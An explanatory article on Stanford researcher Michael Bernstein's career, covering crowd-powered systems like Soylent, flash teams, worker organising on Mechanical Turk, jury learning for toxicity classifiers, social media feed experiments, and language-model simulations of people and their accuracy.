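# Michael Bernstein: Stanford researcher in human-computer interaction and social computing

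## Who is Michael Bernstein, and how did his career begin?

Michael Bernstein is a professor of computer science at Stanford University. His field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the design of computer systems for people and the study of how people use them. He works mainly on social computing, designing and studying systems in which many people talk or work together, such as social media and online work platforms.

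Outside the field, Bernstein is probably best known for the "generative agents" of 2023, simulated people whose behaviour comes from a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and responds to prompts with text). He describes his simulations on his own page as the most cited research in the history of UIST, the main conference on user interface software. He has also co-written a book about temporary online teams, run experiments on social media feeds, and helped set up a Stanford process that requires researchers to address their projects' risks to society before receiving certain grants.

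When Bernstein started, software that needed human judgment had to get it from people. His early work used no language models, and his first well-known systems hired strangers over the internet to supply that judgment while the user waited.

### Stanford and MIT

Bernstein earned his bachelor's degree in Symbolic Systems from Stanford in 2006. The programme combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and psychology. He spent his summers interning, first at a video game studio, then at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and then in Stanford's HCI group. The last internship led to a paper on tools for prototyping physical devices, which won a best paper award at UIST in 2006.

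He moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that September and finished a master's degree in 2008 and a doctorate in 2012. David Karger and Robert Miller advised him, and he belonged to the Haystack and User Interface Design research groups. His first papers there were about the scraps of information that people jot down outside their calendars and address books. Others were about existing online crowds. One of these, a 2011 study of anonymity and short-lived posts on the message board 4chan, won the best paper award at ICWSM, a conference on social media research.

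### A word processor with people in it

Crowdsourcing means giving a task to many people over the internet, often for small payments. By the late 2000s, Amazon's Mechanical Turk had made this cheap and quick to arrange. A requester posts a small job on the site, and a stranger does it for a few cents. Researchers mostly used the site for bulk work, such as labeling large sets of images, and collected the results later. Bernstein wanted to use the crowd inside an interactive program. This is much harder because crowd work is error-prone and slow, as he explained in his doctoral thesis, *Crowd-powered systems* (Bernstein, 2012).

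*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) described an add-on to Microsoft Word that sends parts of a document to Mechanical Turk workers. The name is a joking reference to the film *Soylent Green*, in which the food turns out to be people. The add-on's Shortn tool cuts text, Crowdproof finds and corrects mistakes, and the Human Macro takes any request the writer can put into words, such as changing a passage to the past tense.

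Simply showing a worker a paragraph and asking for a shorter one works badly. The team estimated that roughly 30 percent of the results from open-ended tasks like this were poor. Some workers did the least that would get them paid, fixing one easy thing and stopping. Others did too much, rewriting sentences nobody had asked them to touch. The team responded with a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify, which splits the job into three parts and gives each to different people.

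Suppose a writer selects a wordy paragraph that has to lose two lines.

1. **Find.** Soylent shows the paragraph to a group of workers and asks each of them to mark at least one stretch that could be shorter. The program keeps the stretches that at least a fifth of the workers marked independently.
2. **Fix.** A second group sees the paragraph with one of those stretches highlighted. Each worker rewrites that stretch and nothing else.
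3. **Verify.** A third group reads the rewrites in random order and flags any that contain a bad error of style or change the meaning. The program throws out the ones that the voters reject.

The writer then gets a slider, and dragging it swaps in shorter or longer combinations of the surviving rewrites.

Splitting the work this way keeps lazy workers from choosing the easiest sentence, because the Find group has already chosen the passage, and lets over-eager workers change only a few words. Workers don't vote on their own rewrites. The split also saves time because different workers can fix different passages at once.

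The tests showed that the idea worked, but the results fell short of what a writer would want from an editor. According to a Virginia Tech course blog post, *Reflection on "Soylent"*, Shortn cut texts to between 78 and 90 percent of their original length, Crowdproof caught 67 percent of the errors, and workers on the Human Macro understood what the writer wanted 88 percent of the time. By comparison, Word's own checker in 2010 caught about 30 percent of the same errors, and the crowd and the checker together caught about 82 percent.

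For Shortn, the median wait for workers to take up the jobs was about 18 minutes, and their median working time was about two minutes.

### Paying people to wait

If nearly all the delay comes before anybody starts, making the workers faster saves little time. Cutting recruitment, the time it takes for someone to browse the list of jobs, notice this one and accept it, would save much more. In *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011), Bernstein, Joel Brandt, Miller and Karger recruited workers before the user needed them, an approach they called the retainer model. Workers accept the job in advance for a small wage, and can do other things while they wait as long as they return promptly when a user's request sets off an alert. The team could assemble a crowd this way in about two seconds.

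Having all the workers present at once also makes a different kind of task possible. The team demonstrated this with Adrenaline, a camera that records a short video and has the crowd pick the best frame, such as the best smile or the top of a jump. Adrenaline tracks which part of the video each worker is viewing. When enough workers are hovering around the same part, it cuts the video to that part for everyone, and it repeats this until one frame is left. The user therefore doesn't have to wait for each worker to search the whole video alone and then reconcile their choices. The team called this method rapid refinement, and on average it delivered a photo sooner than the fastest worker did alone. A full search took around ten seconds.

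A retainer costs money even when no request arrives, so a requester has to decide how many people to keep waiting. Bernstein, Karger, Miller and Brandt worked this out a year later, in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (2012), with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Let $c$ be the number of workers the requester wants on retainer. Each request uses one up, and the program starts recruiting a replacement. Let $\rho$ be the average number of requests that arrive in the time one replacement takes. Then, if requests arrive at random, the chance that a new request finds nobody waiting is

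$$P = \frac{\rho^c / c!}{\sum_{i=0}^{c} \rho^i / i!}$$

This is Erlang's loss formula, which telephone engineers had long used to decide how many lines an exchange needs. With $\rho = 1$, two workers on retainer leave one request in five without an immediate helper. Four workers bring that down to one in 65. The risk falls much faster than the wage bill rises, at least at first, and this is why the scheme is affordable at all. (The team also tried calling workers back slightly before a request was due, which got them started about half a second after it came.)

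It is also affordable because workers are paid very little to wait at their computers. In *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013), Bernstein and seven co-authors asked what would have to change before people would want their own children to do such work.

In addition to paying people for work, Bernstein's thesis techniques included drawing on people who know things strangers can't, and reusing what crowds have already done without being asked. In *Collabio* (2009), a game he built with Microsoft researchers, players described their friends with tags and tried to guess the tags others had chosen, which built up a usable record of who knew about what. He and another Microsoft group applied the second approach to search queries too rare for a search engine's staff to write answers to. They used logs of past searches to find pages where people had apparently found what they wanted, then paid workers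 to turn those pages into short answers.

### From Facebook to full professor

After MIT, Bernstein spent July to December 2012 as a postdoctoral researcher on Facebook's data science team. The main result was a study comparing how many people see a post with how many its writer thinks have seen it. On average, users guessed about 27 percent of the true figure. Logs from 222,000 users also showed that visible signals, such as likes and comments, were a poor guide to the real audience. The collaboration continued after he left, and he later worked with Eytan Bakshy and Dean Eckles to release PlanOut, open-source software for running experiments on websites.

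He joined Stanford as an assistant professor in January 2013. The date of his promotion to associate professor is less clear, but he held that rank by the 2021–22 academic year. That year, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Michael Bernstein*, he held a fellowship at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences to develop theory and designs for "pro-social" social media. He became a full professor on 1 August 2025, according to Stanford University's *Report of the president* (2025).

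By then he also had a post at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which the university founded in 2019 for research, teaching and policy work on AI. The July 2024 version of Stanford HAI's *Michael Bernstein* introduced him by his computer science titles. He became a Senior Fellow of the institute on 1 January 2025. An earlier *Report of the president* gives the term as three years, to the end of 2027.

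Bernstein has put a lot of work into undergraduate teaching. In *Teaching Statement*, he describes a social computing course whose first assignment is to "go viral", so that students find out how hard it is to design social behaviour. He also created a course for younger students who could not get into a research group. More than 75 students a year now do supervised projects in it, and several teams a year publish their findings. He and his colleague Ramesh Johari started Carta, a website that over 90 percent of Stanford students use to plan their courses. Stanford made him a Bass University Fellow for his contributions to undergraduate education, and he was due to serve as interim director of Symbolic Systems, the degree programme he took himself, for 2024–25.

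Bernstein lists ten former doctoral students. Three are now professors: Mitchell Gordon at MIT, Ranjay Krishna at the University of Washington, and Niloufar Salehi at the University of California, Berkeley. The other seven work in industry, including Joon Sung Park, who led the generative agents work and is now chief executive of Simile, which he and Bernstein co-founded.

### Awards

Bernstein's early awards were closely tied to his crowdsourcing work. MIT gave his thesis the George M. Sprowls Award for the best doctoral thesis in computer science in 2012. In 2014 the US National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty. According to the project's title in his late 2015 curriculum vitae, it aimed to make "expert crowdsourcing" possible through coordination, targeted contributions and education. The project shifted his focus from the interchangeable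 workers of Find-Fix-Verify, who needed no particular skill, to people with professions.

Bernstein later received a Sloan Research Fellowship, which the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gives to early-career scientists for their overall record and promise rather than for a single piece of work. He received it between 2015, when his CV did not list it, and July 2024, when his HAI page did.

Soylent won the best student paper award when it appeared in 2010, and the UIST conference gave it the Lasting Impact Award in 2020. By then, hardly anyone was using Mechanical Turk to shorten paragraphs, but other researchers could still use Soylent's method of splitting a vague job into small steps, giving the steps to different workers, and having some of them check the others. The method applies to any unreliable worker, who may not have to be human.

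In 2021, the Computer History Museum chose Bernstein for the Tech for Humanity Prize for a project he had yet to build, a "jury-based approach" to machine learning meant to reduce bias by taking account of diverse perspectives. It was the prize's first year, and according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which paid for it, he and the bioengineer Mercy Nyamewaa Asiedu shared $100,000.

### On leave at Simile

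Since autumn 2025, Bernstein has divided his time between Stanford and Simile, a company that sells simulations of people's answers and choices. His own page lists him as a co-founder. Toolradar, a software directory, gives his title as Chief Product Officer in its entry *Simile*. The description there probably came from the company, since it refers to Simile as "we". In late July 2026, Bain Capital Ventures, a Simile investor, still included him in the team it was backing in *The Human Layer of AI*.

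Sources differ slightly on when his leave ends. Stanford University's *Computer Science* directory lists him on partial leave from 1 October 2025 to 30 June 2026. In the latest dated statement, on a page archived on 19 July 2026, Bernstein wrote that he was "on leave from Stanford until Fall 2026" and was not teaching or doing committee work, but was still advising his research group and planning to admit graduate students.

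## What did he learn about organising people and representing their disagreements?

Bernstein's early systems hired people who needed no particular skill and had them vote on one another's work. This works for shortening a paragraph, but designing an app takes people with different professions who depend on one another's results. Voting is also a poor way to decide whether a comment is offensive, because the people who are outvoted may not be wrong. Much of Bernstein's work at Stanford has been about these two problems.

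### Teams assembled by software

Bernstein studied expert teams mainly with Melissa Valentine, a management scholar at Stanford. Bernstein and Valentine recall in an extract from their book, Porchlight Books' *Leading the Future of Work*, that a doctoral student, Daniela Retelny, heard each of them give a talk and decided they should meet.

In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues introduced flash teams, which are groups of paid experts who come together online for a single project. Their software, Foundry, used the freelance marketplace oDesk, now called Upwork.

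The person who wants the work done lays it out on a timeline as a series of blocks. Each block has a task, the skill it needs, a target time, and labels for what the worker receives and what they hand on. To turn a sketch of an app into a working prototype, the blocks run roughly like this:

1. A designer turns the sketch into a rough mock-up.
2. A usability researcher lists the mock-up's faults, and the designer revises it.
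3. A web developer builds a working version.
4. The researcher tries it on at least three people, and the developer fixes the problems they run into.

When a worker finishes a block, they upload the result to a shared folder and Foundry notifies the next person. If someone runs late, Foundry prompts them for a new estimate and emails everyone whose work comes later. One named worker is responsible for each block and can ask for extra help. Some blocks can start on partial results, so the designer can fix the first faults while the researcher is still looking for more.

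The labels let Foundry search earlier teams' blocks for a chain that leads from what a new user has to what they want. In Retelny and colleagues' example, a user has a photograph of themselves and wants to appear in a video game. Foundry could send the photograph through a fashion designer's block from a theatre project, an illustrator's from an e-book and a 3D modeller's from a product mock-up.

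To test flash teams, the researchers randomly divided 22 freelancers into six teams and asked each to build a small party-planning app from the same sketch. Three teams followed Foundry's blocks. The other three had the same chat and shared folder but made their own plans. All six produced an acceptable app. The flash teams needed 13 hours and 2 minutes of work on average, and the self-managed teams 23 hours and 47 minutes. The self-managed teams spent some of the extra time on tasks that members invented while waiting for a colleague.

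The experiment had only six teams. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.05, meaning a 5 percent chance of a gap at least this large if the blocks made no difference. That was the lowest value their test could give, because six teams can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The self-managed teams also had to come up with a plan, while the flash teams were given a good one. So the experiment suggests that a ready-made plan saves strangers a lot of time, but it doesn't show that software beats a human project manager, a comparison the researchers left for later. The team that finished soonest, in under 12 and a half hours, was self-managed. It was also the most expensive, with more than 29 hours of paid work.

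### Letting the team change the plan

Flash teams only work if somebody knows the steps in advance. When the group tried them on more open-ended projects, the teams kept failing. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues replaced the fixed sequence with something closer to a company's organisation chart.

Each worker fills a role, such as back-end developer, under a team lead who reports to the project's leader. This lets people who have never met work out whom to ask for what, as on a film set. Any worker can copy the organisation chart, change the tasks, roles or who reports to whom, and send the new version up one level for approval. Programmers use the same procedure, called a pull request, to propose changes to shared code. When a leader adds a role, Foundry emails people who have already passed a skills test and offers the job to the first who responds.

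Three leaders from outside the research team tried this for six weeks each. One built an app that lets ambulance crews report injuries to the hospital on the way there, another built a storytelling card game, and the third built a website for planning workshops at the consulting firm Accenture. They employed 93 freelancers in total, and automatic hiring took a median of under 14 minutes. The card game had a team of twelve poets. The ambulance project needed someone who knew US medical privacy law, and when its leader couldn't find anyone on Upwork, he hired a security engineer in Egypt to learn it.

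The charts changed constantly, with 566 approved or proposed revisions. This made the hierarchy more flexible, but team leads still made 68 percent of the revisions. Ordinary workers made only about 9 percent, going by the figures for each project. (Valentine and colleagues put the workers' share at 22 percent in their text, apparently because they swapped it with the leaders' share.)

Independent experts judged all three products acceptable. The study shows that such an organisation can finish a complicated project, but it had no comparison group, so it does not show whether an ordinary team would have done it better or more cheaply.

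### The case for hiring in minutes

Valentine and Bernstein's book *Flash Teams*, which MIT Press published in 2025, uses these experiments to make an argument about why companies exist. In the 1930s, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms employ people permanently, rather than hiring a contractor for each job, because finding and contracting with people takes time and effort. Valentine and Bernstein argue that online marketplaces have reduced that time and effort so much that managers can stop thinking of experts as scarce. When the first flash teams study came out, US firms took 14 to 25 days to fill a job, and they wanted to know what would happen if it took 14 to 25 minutes.

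The argument also covers companies that borrow their own employees from other departments for a few hours. It mostly leaves out work that people have to do in person. AI's role is to help choose whom to hire, and in what order, and to help manage the team afterwards.

In a Stanford HAI interview, *Flash Teams* (2025), Valentine said that anyone with an idea can now pull together as many qualified people as they need. Those people still have to be paid, and the researchers covered the $46,191 cost of the ambulance app, the book's opening example.

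Bernstein also said in the same interview that the roles in flash teams change quickly but the people often stay. Valentine and colleagues had seen this in 2017, when leaders who could hire a stranger within minutes often rehired someone who already knew the project. This weakens the argument from Coase a little, because even if finding someone takes little time or effort, a new person still has to get to know the project and the people on it.

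### What workers could do for themselves

Cheap hiring also makes workers easy to replace. Valentine and colleagues warned that flash organizations could drive down wages and impose rigid working conditions. When Stanford HAI asked about the risks in 2025, Bernstein replied that "bad managers are bad managers" in any kind of team, and that managers who don't try to understand and support their workers will harm them. He and Valentine give advice on good management in the book, but workers whose managers ignore it need other protection.

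*We Are Dynamo* (2015), an earlier paper by Salehi, Irani and colleagues, describes more than a year spent among workers on Mechanical Turk, where Bernstein had found the crowds for Soylent. Employers there could refuse to pay for finished work, and workers had little legal help in getting the money. Many also feared that Amazon would close their accounts if they organised.

Niloufar Salehi led the design of Dynamo, a website where Mechanical Turk workers could organise without giving their names. To join, a worker accepted a small Mechanical Turk job that was open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks. The job gave them a one-time code, and they picked a random name such as "light_dragonfly". Dynamo kept no record connecting their Dynamo and Mechanical Turk accounts. Members proposed ideas in up to 140 characters, and an idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favour and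 more for than against.

In six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. One produced guidelines for academics who use Mechanical Turk, covering issues such as fair pay and privacy. That campaign began after a researcher put fabricated data into Turkopticon, a site where workers rate employers. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews a study's risks to participants, had approved the research. In all, 171 workers and 45 researchers signed the guidelines. The other campaign asked workers to write to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about who they were, and 21 published their letters.

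Both campaigns nearly failed. Salehi and colleagues found that they stalled whenever the next step looked like too much work, and that whoever took that step tended to start an argument. One worker saved the guidelines by spending twenty hours finishing the draft. Some workers worried that the letters would attract lawmakers' attention and endanger the whole site. The researchers ended up setting deadlines, calming arguments, and drafting text they promised to withdraw if anyone objected. They concluded that no software could have done this work.

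Dynamo gave workers a public voice, but very little bargaining power. The guidelines bind only researchers who choose to follow them.

### Choosing a jury for an algorithm

Crowd workers also serve as annotators, who label the examples used to train AI models. Usually several annotators label each example, and the developer keeps the majority's answer. If three find a comment harmless and two find it offensive, the developer trains the model to treat the comment as harmless and discards the other two answers.

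Labelling by majority vote loses little when the question is whether a photo shows a cat. But in the social media comments used in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), annotators disagreed 36 percent of the time about whether a comment was "toxic", the field's loose word for abusive or offensive. Majority labels can also make a model look much better than it is. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a toxicity model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers properly counted the answers of people outside the majority.

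Mitchell Gordon led the project, the one behind Bernstein's Tech for Humanity Prize. The method goes like this:

1. **Predict each annotator's answer.** The team trained a model on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). It combines the comment's text with the annotator's identity and the groups they belong to, much as a streaming service predicts what a particular customer will think of a film. For a new comment, it estimates the rating each annotator would give.
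2. **Choose the jury's make-up.** The developer fills the seats, usually twelve, by description, for example six women and six men. The make-up can also depend on the comment, with more Black women when the comment is about a Black woman.
3. **Combine the verdicts.** The program draws many juries that fit the description, 100 in the tests. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

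With $\hat r_i$ as the predicted rating of annotator $i$, and $J_1$ to $J_{100}$ as the juries, the verdict is

$$V = \operatorname{median}_{k=1,\ldots,100}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i \in J_k}\hat r_i\right)$$

A verdict of 1 or more counts as toxic. The developer also sees how many of the juries disagreed.

In an invented example, with juries of only three to keep it short, someone comments under a news story, "She only got the job because they needed a woman." The model predicts that the two women among the annotators would rate the comment's toxicity 2.0 and 1.4, and the three men 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. A majority label would be "not toxic", since three of the five ratings are below 1.

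Suppose the developer asks for one woman and two men. Six such juries are possible, with averages from 0.67 to 1.10. The median is 0.88, so the comment stays up, although two of the six juries would have removed it. With two women and one man, there are three possible juries. Their averages are 1.20, 1.27 and 1.43, so the comment comes down.

The model predicted individuals' ratings fairly well. On new comments, it was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating annotators as individuals. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for Black annotators (off by 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). Jury learning nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62 respectively.

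The team then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 who gave usable answers chose juries that were far more diverse than the standard classifier's annotators, 74 percent of whom were White. Their juries reversed about 14 percent of that classifier's decisions, particularly on comments that annotators already disagreed about. This shows that the choice of jury matters in practice, but not that the new decisions were better, because there is no agreed right answer to compare them with.

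Gordon and colleagues accepted that whoever chooses the jury may choose badly. They wrote that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use its jury to dodge blame for its own policies. They defended the approach by arguing that an ordinary classifier also reflects some people's views more than others', but without anyone deliberately choosing whose. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can argue about it.

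That is a good argument for making the choice in the open, but it doesn't settle who should make it. In a US court, the two sides contest the selection of jurors, whereas in jury learning whoever runs the classifier can decide alone. The jurors have even less say, since they never see the comment or discuss it with each other, and the model may mispredict their views.

### Reordering other people's feeds

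Feed ranking, which automatically orders the posts a social media user sees, also favours some views over others. Platforms largely rank by engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and shares. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no sign that showing posts chronologically, or changing how much people saw from their own side, affected polarisation, although many people suspect that ranking by engagement makes supporters of rival parties dislike each other more.

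Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, focused on particular posts instead. (*Science* published the final version in 2025, with Bernstein as the last author.) They took eight attitudes from earlier political research, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. They then used a language model to count how many of the eight each political post expressed, and targeted posts with four or more, which were about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

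The researchers didn't need X's help, because they changed the feed after X had sent it. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts before they appeared on screen and sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered them. This added about three seconds when the feed first opened. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, and the researchers could use only posts that X had sent to someone in the study. To show someone more hostile posts, they had to take them from other participants' feeds.

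In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. The researchers changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, one treatment group saw 91 percent fewer of the targeted posts than its control group, and another saw 23 percent more than its own control group. The day after the experiment ended, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

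People who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party normally take about three years to shift that much. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from -4.79 to -0.17, so either effect could be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimate. The two effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which supports the finding.

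Less hostile feeds also made people less angry and sad while they were scrolling, though not in the survey afterwards. Seventy-four percent of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and shared posts, which would matter to a platform worried about its business. But they allowed that a larger study might find small losses.

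The experiment altered feeds for only seven days, so it can't show whether the warmer feelings last or what would happen if X did this to everyone for a year. The effect might build up, or it might fade as people got used to the change, and politicians might start writing different posts if hostile ones stopped reaching readers. Removing nearly all of these posts warmed people's feelings by only about two degrees. Perhaps a week is too short to undo years of exposure, or perhaps most of the hostility comes from somewhere other than the feed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

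### Letting users set the values

In the X experiment, the researchers decided which posts were bad for democracy. Some of their choices are debatable. For instance, opposing cooperation with the other party can be an ordinary political position.

Bernstein's later work on ranking gives users more choice over what their feeds promote. *Value alignment* here means making a feed reflect values that somebody has deliberately chosen. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) observes that feeds already promote some values as a by-product of optimising for engagement. The researchers built a broad set of basic human values from cultural psychology, and the trade-offs between them, into the ranking. Users set controls for the values they want to see, and the feed changes accordingly. In two studies, users could recognise the values in the reordered feeds and adjust the feeds to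 match their own ideals.

Users have only partial control, though, because the researchers pick the list of values, software classifies which posts express them, and the platform decides whether to offer the controls. User control may also do little to reduce polarisation, since people who enjoy political fights have no particular reason to choose to see fewer of them.

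## How do his simulations of people work, and how accurate are they?

The experiment on X needed more than a thousand volunteers and could only test a change the researchers had already built. Bernstein has spent much of the 2020s on a possible shortcut, which is to simulate the participants with a language model. His main partners are Joon Sung Park, who started his doctorate at Stanford in 2020, and Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who led the group that coined the term "foundation model" for large general-purpose AI models.

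In *Simulation*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Park recalls a game the three of them played early on, in which they imagined looking back from ten years in the future to see which use of these models had mattered most. Their answer was re-creating the world we live in. Personal assistants came a close second, but Park thought an assistant would first need a good model of its user.

They started with a smaller project, *Social Simulacra* (2022), written with three colleagues. It used a language model to fill a planned online community with invented users. A chain of prompts produced short descriptions of the users and then of what they did on the site, so a designer could get some idea of how people might behave there before anyone had signed up.

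### A town of 25 characters

A language model can write a plausible reply from a troll to a single post, but keeping a character consistent over several days is harder, because what the character does on Tuesday should depend on what happened on Monday. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) tackled this in *Generative Agents* with 25 characters in Smallville, a video game town modelled on *The Sims*. Each character started with a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, lives with his wife and son, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. ChatGPT generated everything the characters did and said.

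The program keeps a written record of everything each character sees and does, down to entries such as "The refrigerator is empty." The whole record was too long for the model to read, and irrelevant entries could distract it. So the program gives every memory a score and puts only the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

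- **Recency** falls by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. After a day it is down to about 89 percent, and after a week to 43 percent.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the program stores the memory. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8.
- **Relevance** measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns both into lists of numbers and compares them.

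The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1, so they count equally.

With retrieval alone, the characters are poor at drawing conclusions. When the researchers asked Klaus, a student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he picked the dormitory neighbour he passed most often, although the two barely spoke. Park and colleagues added reflection to address this. Two or three times a game day, once enough important things have happened, the program prompts the model to list questions that the character's 100 latest memories could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and has the model write conclusions, such as that Klaus is dedicated to his research, and cite the evidence for them. The program stores these conclusions as new memories, which later reflections can build on. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who also cared about her research.

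The last part is planning. The model drafts a rough plan for the day, then breaks it into smaller and smaller actions. The program stores the plans as memories too. A character can drop its plan in response to events. For example, if a user sets the stove to "burning", Isabella turns it off and makes breakfast again.

### The Valentine's party

Isabella runs the town's café, and the researchers gave her the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. They also gave Maria, one of her regulars, a crush on Klaus. The program produced the rest. Isabella invited people as she ran into them and spent the previous afternoon decorating with Maria's help. Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Five characters turned up at the right time. In an ordinary video game, a developer would have had to script all this.

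News of Sam's run for mayor also spread through conversation. Sam told Tom at the grocery store, and later that day Tom discussed Sam's chances with John, who had heard about the candidacy from someone else.

Park and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by interviewing the characters about their memories, plans and likely reactions, and comparing the full design with versions that lacked some of its parts. Memory, reflection and planning each made the answers more believable. The most common errors were failing to retrieve the right memory, adding invented details to a real one, and speaking in an overly formal style that came from the underlying model.

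These tests measured whether the behaviour looked believable, which may be all a game designer needs. They couldn't measure accuracy because there is no real Isabella to compare with the simulated one. Five guests came to her party, but we can't infer from this how many people would come to a real one.

Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, found that a population of such characters can differ from a human one. They had GPT-4 invent 310 people in the Smallville style, with occupations that roughly matched the census for England and Wales, and asked each to rate itself on 1,710 adjectives, as real people had done in a 2004 study. The personality structure in the ratings only partly matched the human one. All 310 also gave identical answers for a few words, including "murderous", "lewd" and "illiterate".

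### Simulating 1,052 real people

The researchers next simulated real people, so that they could check the answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults in the summer of 2024. The version of the paper current in November 2026 has a new title, uses a newer model and reports new results, some of them less favorable than the originals.

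Each participant first talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script sociologists had written for another project, beginning with the participant's life story, and asked its own follow-up questions along the way. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

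The simulation is simpler than Smallville. The program puts a participant's entire interview transcript into the prompt, and the model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version) predicts that person's answers. Another version also includes the participant's survey answers, except those the model has to predict.

The table shows how often each method matched participants' original GSS answers. The last two columns, calculated from the first, give two ways to interpret these results.

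| Method | Answers matched | Divided by test-retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from interviews | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later (test-retest agreement) | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

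People don't always agree with themselves, so it would be unfair to expect 100 percent from a simulation. Dividing by test-retest agreement allows for this, and gives the best simulation an impressive 92 percent (72.8/79.5). But on the same scale, someone who ignored the individuals entirely and always chose the commonest answer would score 75 percent. The last column starts from there instead:

$$\frac{72.8-59.3}{79.5-59.3}\approx 0.67$$

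By this measure, the best simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. This is still an achievement, especially since simulations that use only demographics close almost none of that gap. The comparison also slightly understates the simulations' usefulness, because nobody knows the most common answer to a new question until they have run the survey.

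The famous 85 percent figure comes from the 2024 version. Using interviews, an older model, GPT-4o, matched 68.85 percent of participants' answers, while the participants matched 81.25 percent of their own when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, so the agents were 85 percent as accurate as the participants themselves. One of Latent Space's hosts wrongly shortened this to "85 percent accurate".

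Much shorter interviews still provide most of the benefit. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and for about four in ten they contained information from which the model could infer it. For instance, if a participant mentioned being in school, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work.

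Two of the 2024 conclusions look weaker now. Park and colleagues originally found interviews more informative than survey answers, but in the current version the two do equally well. The 2024 test put surveys at more of a disadvantage, because it withheld every answer in the same category as the question. Park and colleagues also reported in 2024 that interviews reduced differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. In the current version, the racial gap is 1.8 points wider with interviews alone than with demographics, and the ideological gap narrows clearly only when the model has survey answers.

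### Games and experiments

The simulations were much worse at predicting what people do with money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. With each game's choices on a scale from 0 to 1, participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. Simulations based on demographics were off by 0.27, and those based on interviews and surveys by 0.29, so the two-hour interviews did not make the predictions more accurate.

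The simulated players erred partly by staying too close to the choices that earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

In the five experiments, the simulations exaggerated the effects. With interviews and surveys, the median effect was 4.9 times as large as in the real participants, and with demographics it was 8.2 times as large. The simulated effects were generally larger where the real ones were larger (a correlation of 0.92), although five experiments are very few to judge by.

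A researcher who uses a simulation to plan a study could recruit too few participants because of this exaggeration. The number a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so if the simulation overstated the effect by a factor of 4.9, the study would have roughly one twenty-fourth of the participants it needs.

### Can better data fix the faults?

Bernstein thinks faults like these can be fixed. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, a 2025 position paper he wrote with seven co-authors, makes that case. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) summarise its argument in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, a study of attitudes to retirement that Bernstein also co-wrote. They say simulations can fulfil their promise if researchers solve five tractable problems: simulated people may be too alike (diversity), misrepresent some groups (bias), try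 too hard to please (sycophancy), reach human-looking answers in unhuman ways (alienness), or fail in unfamiliar situations (generalization). The proposed remedies include giving the model much more context about each person and training it on social science data.

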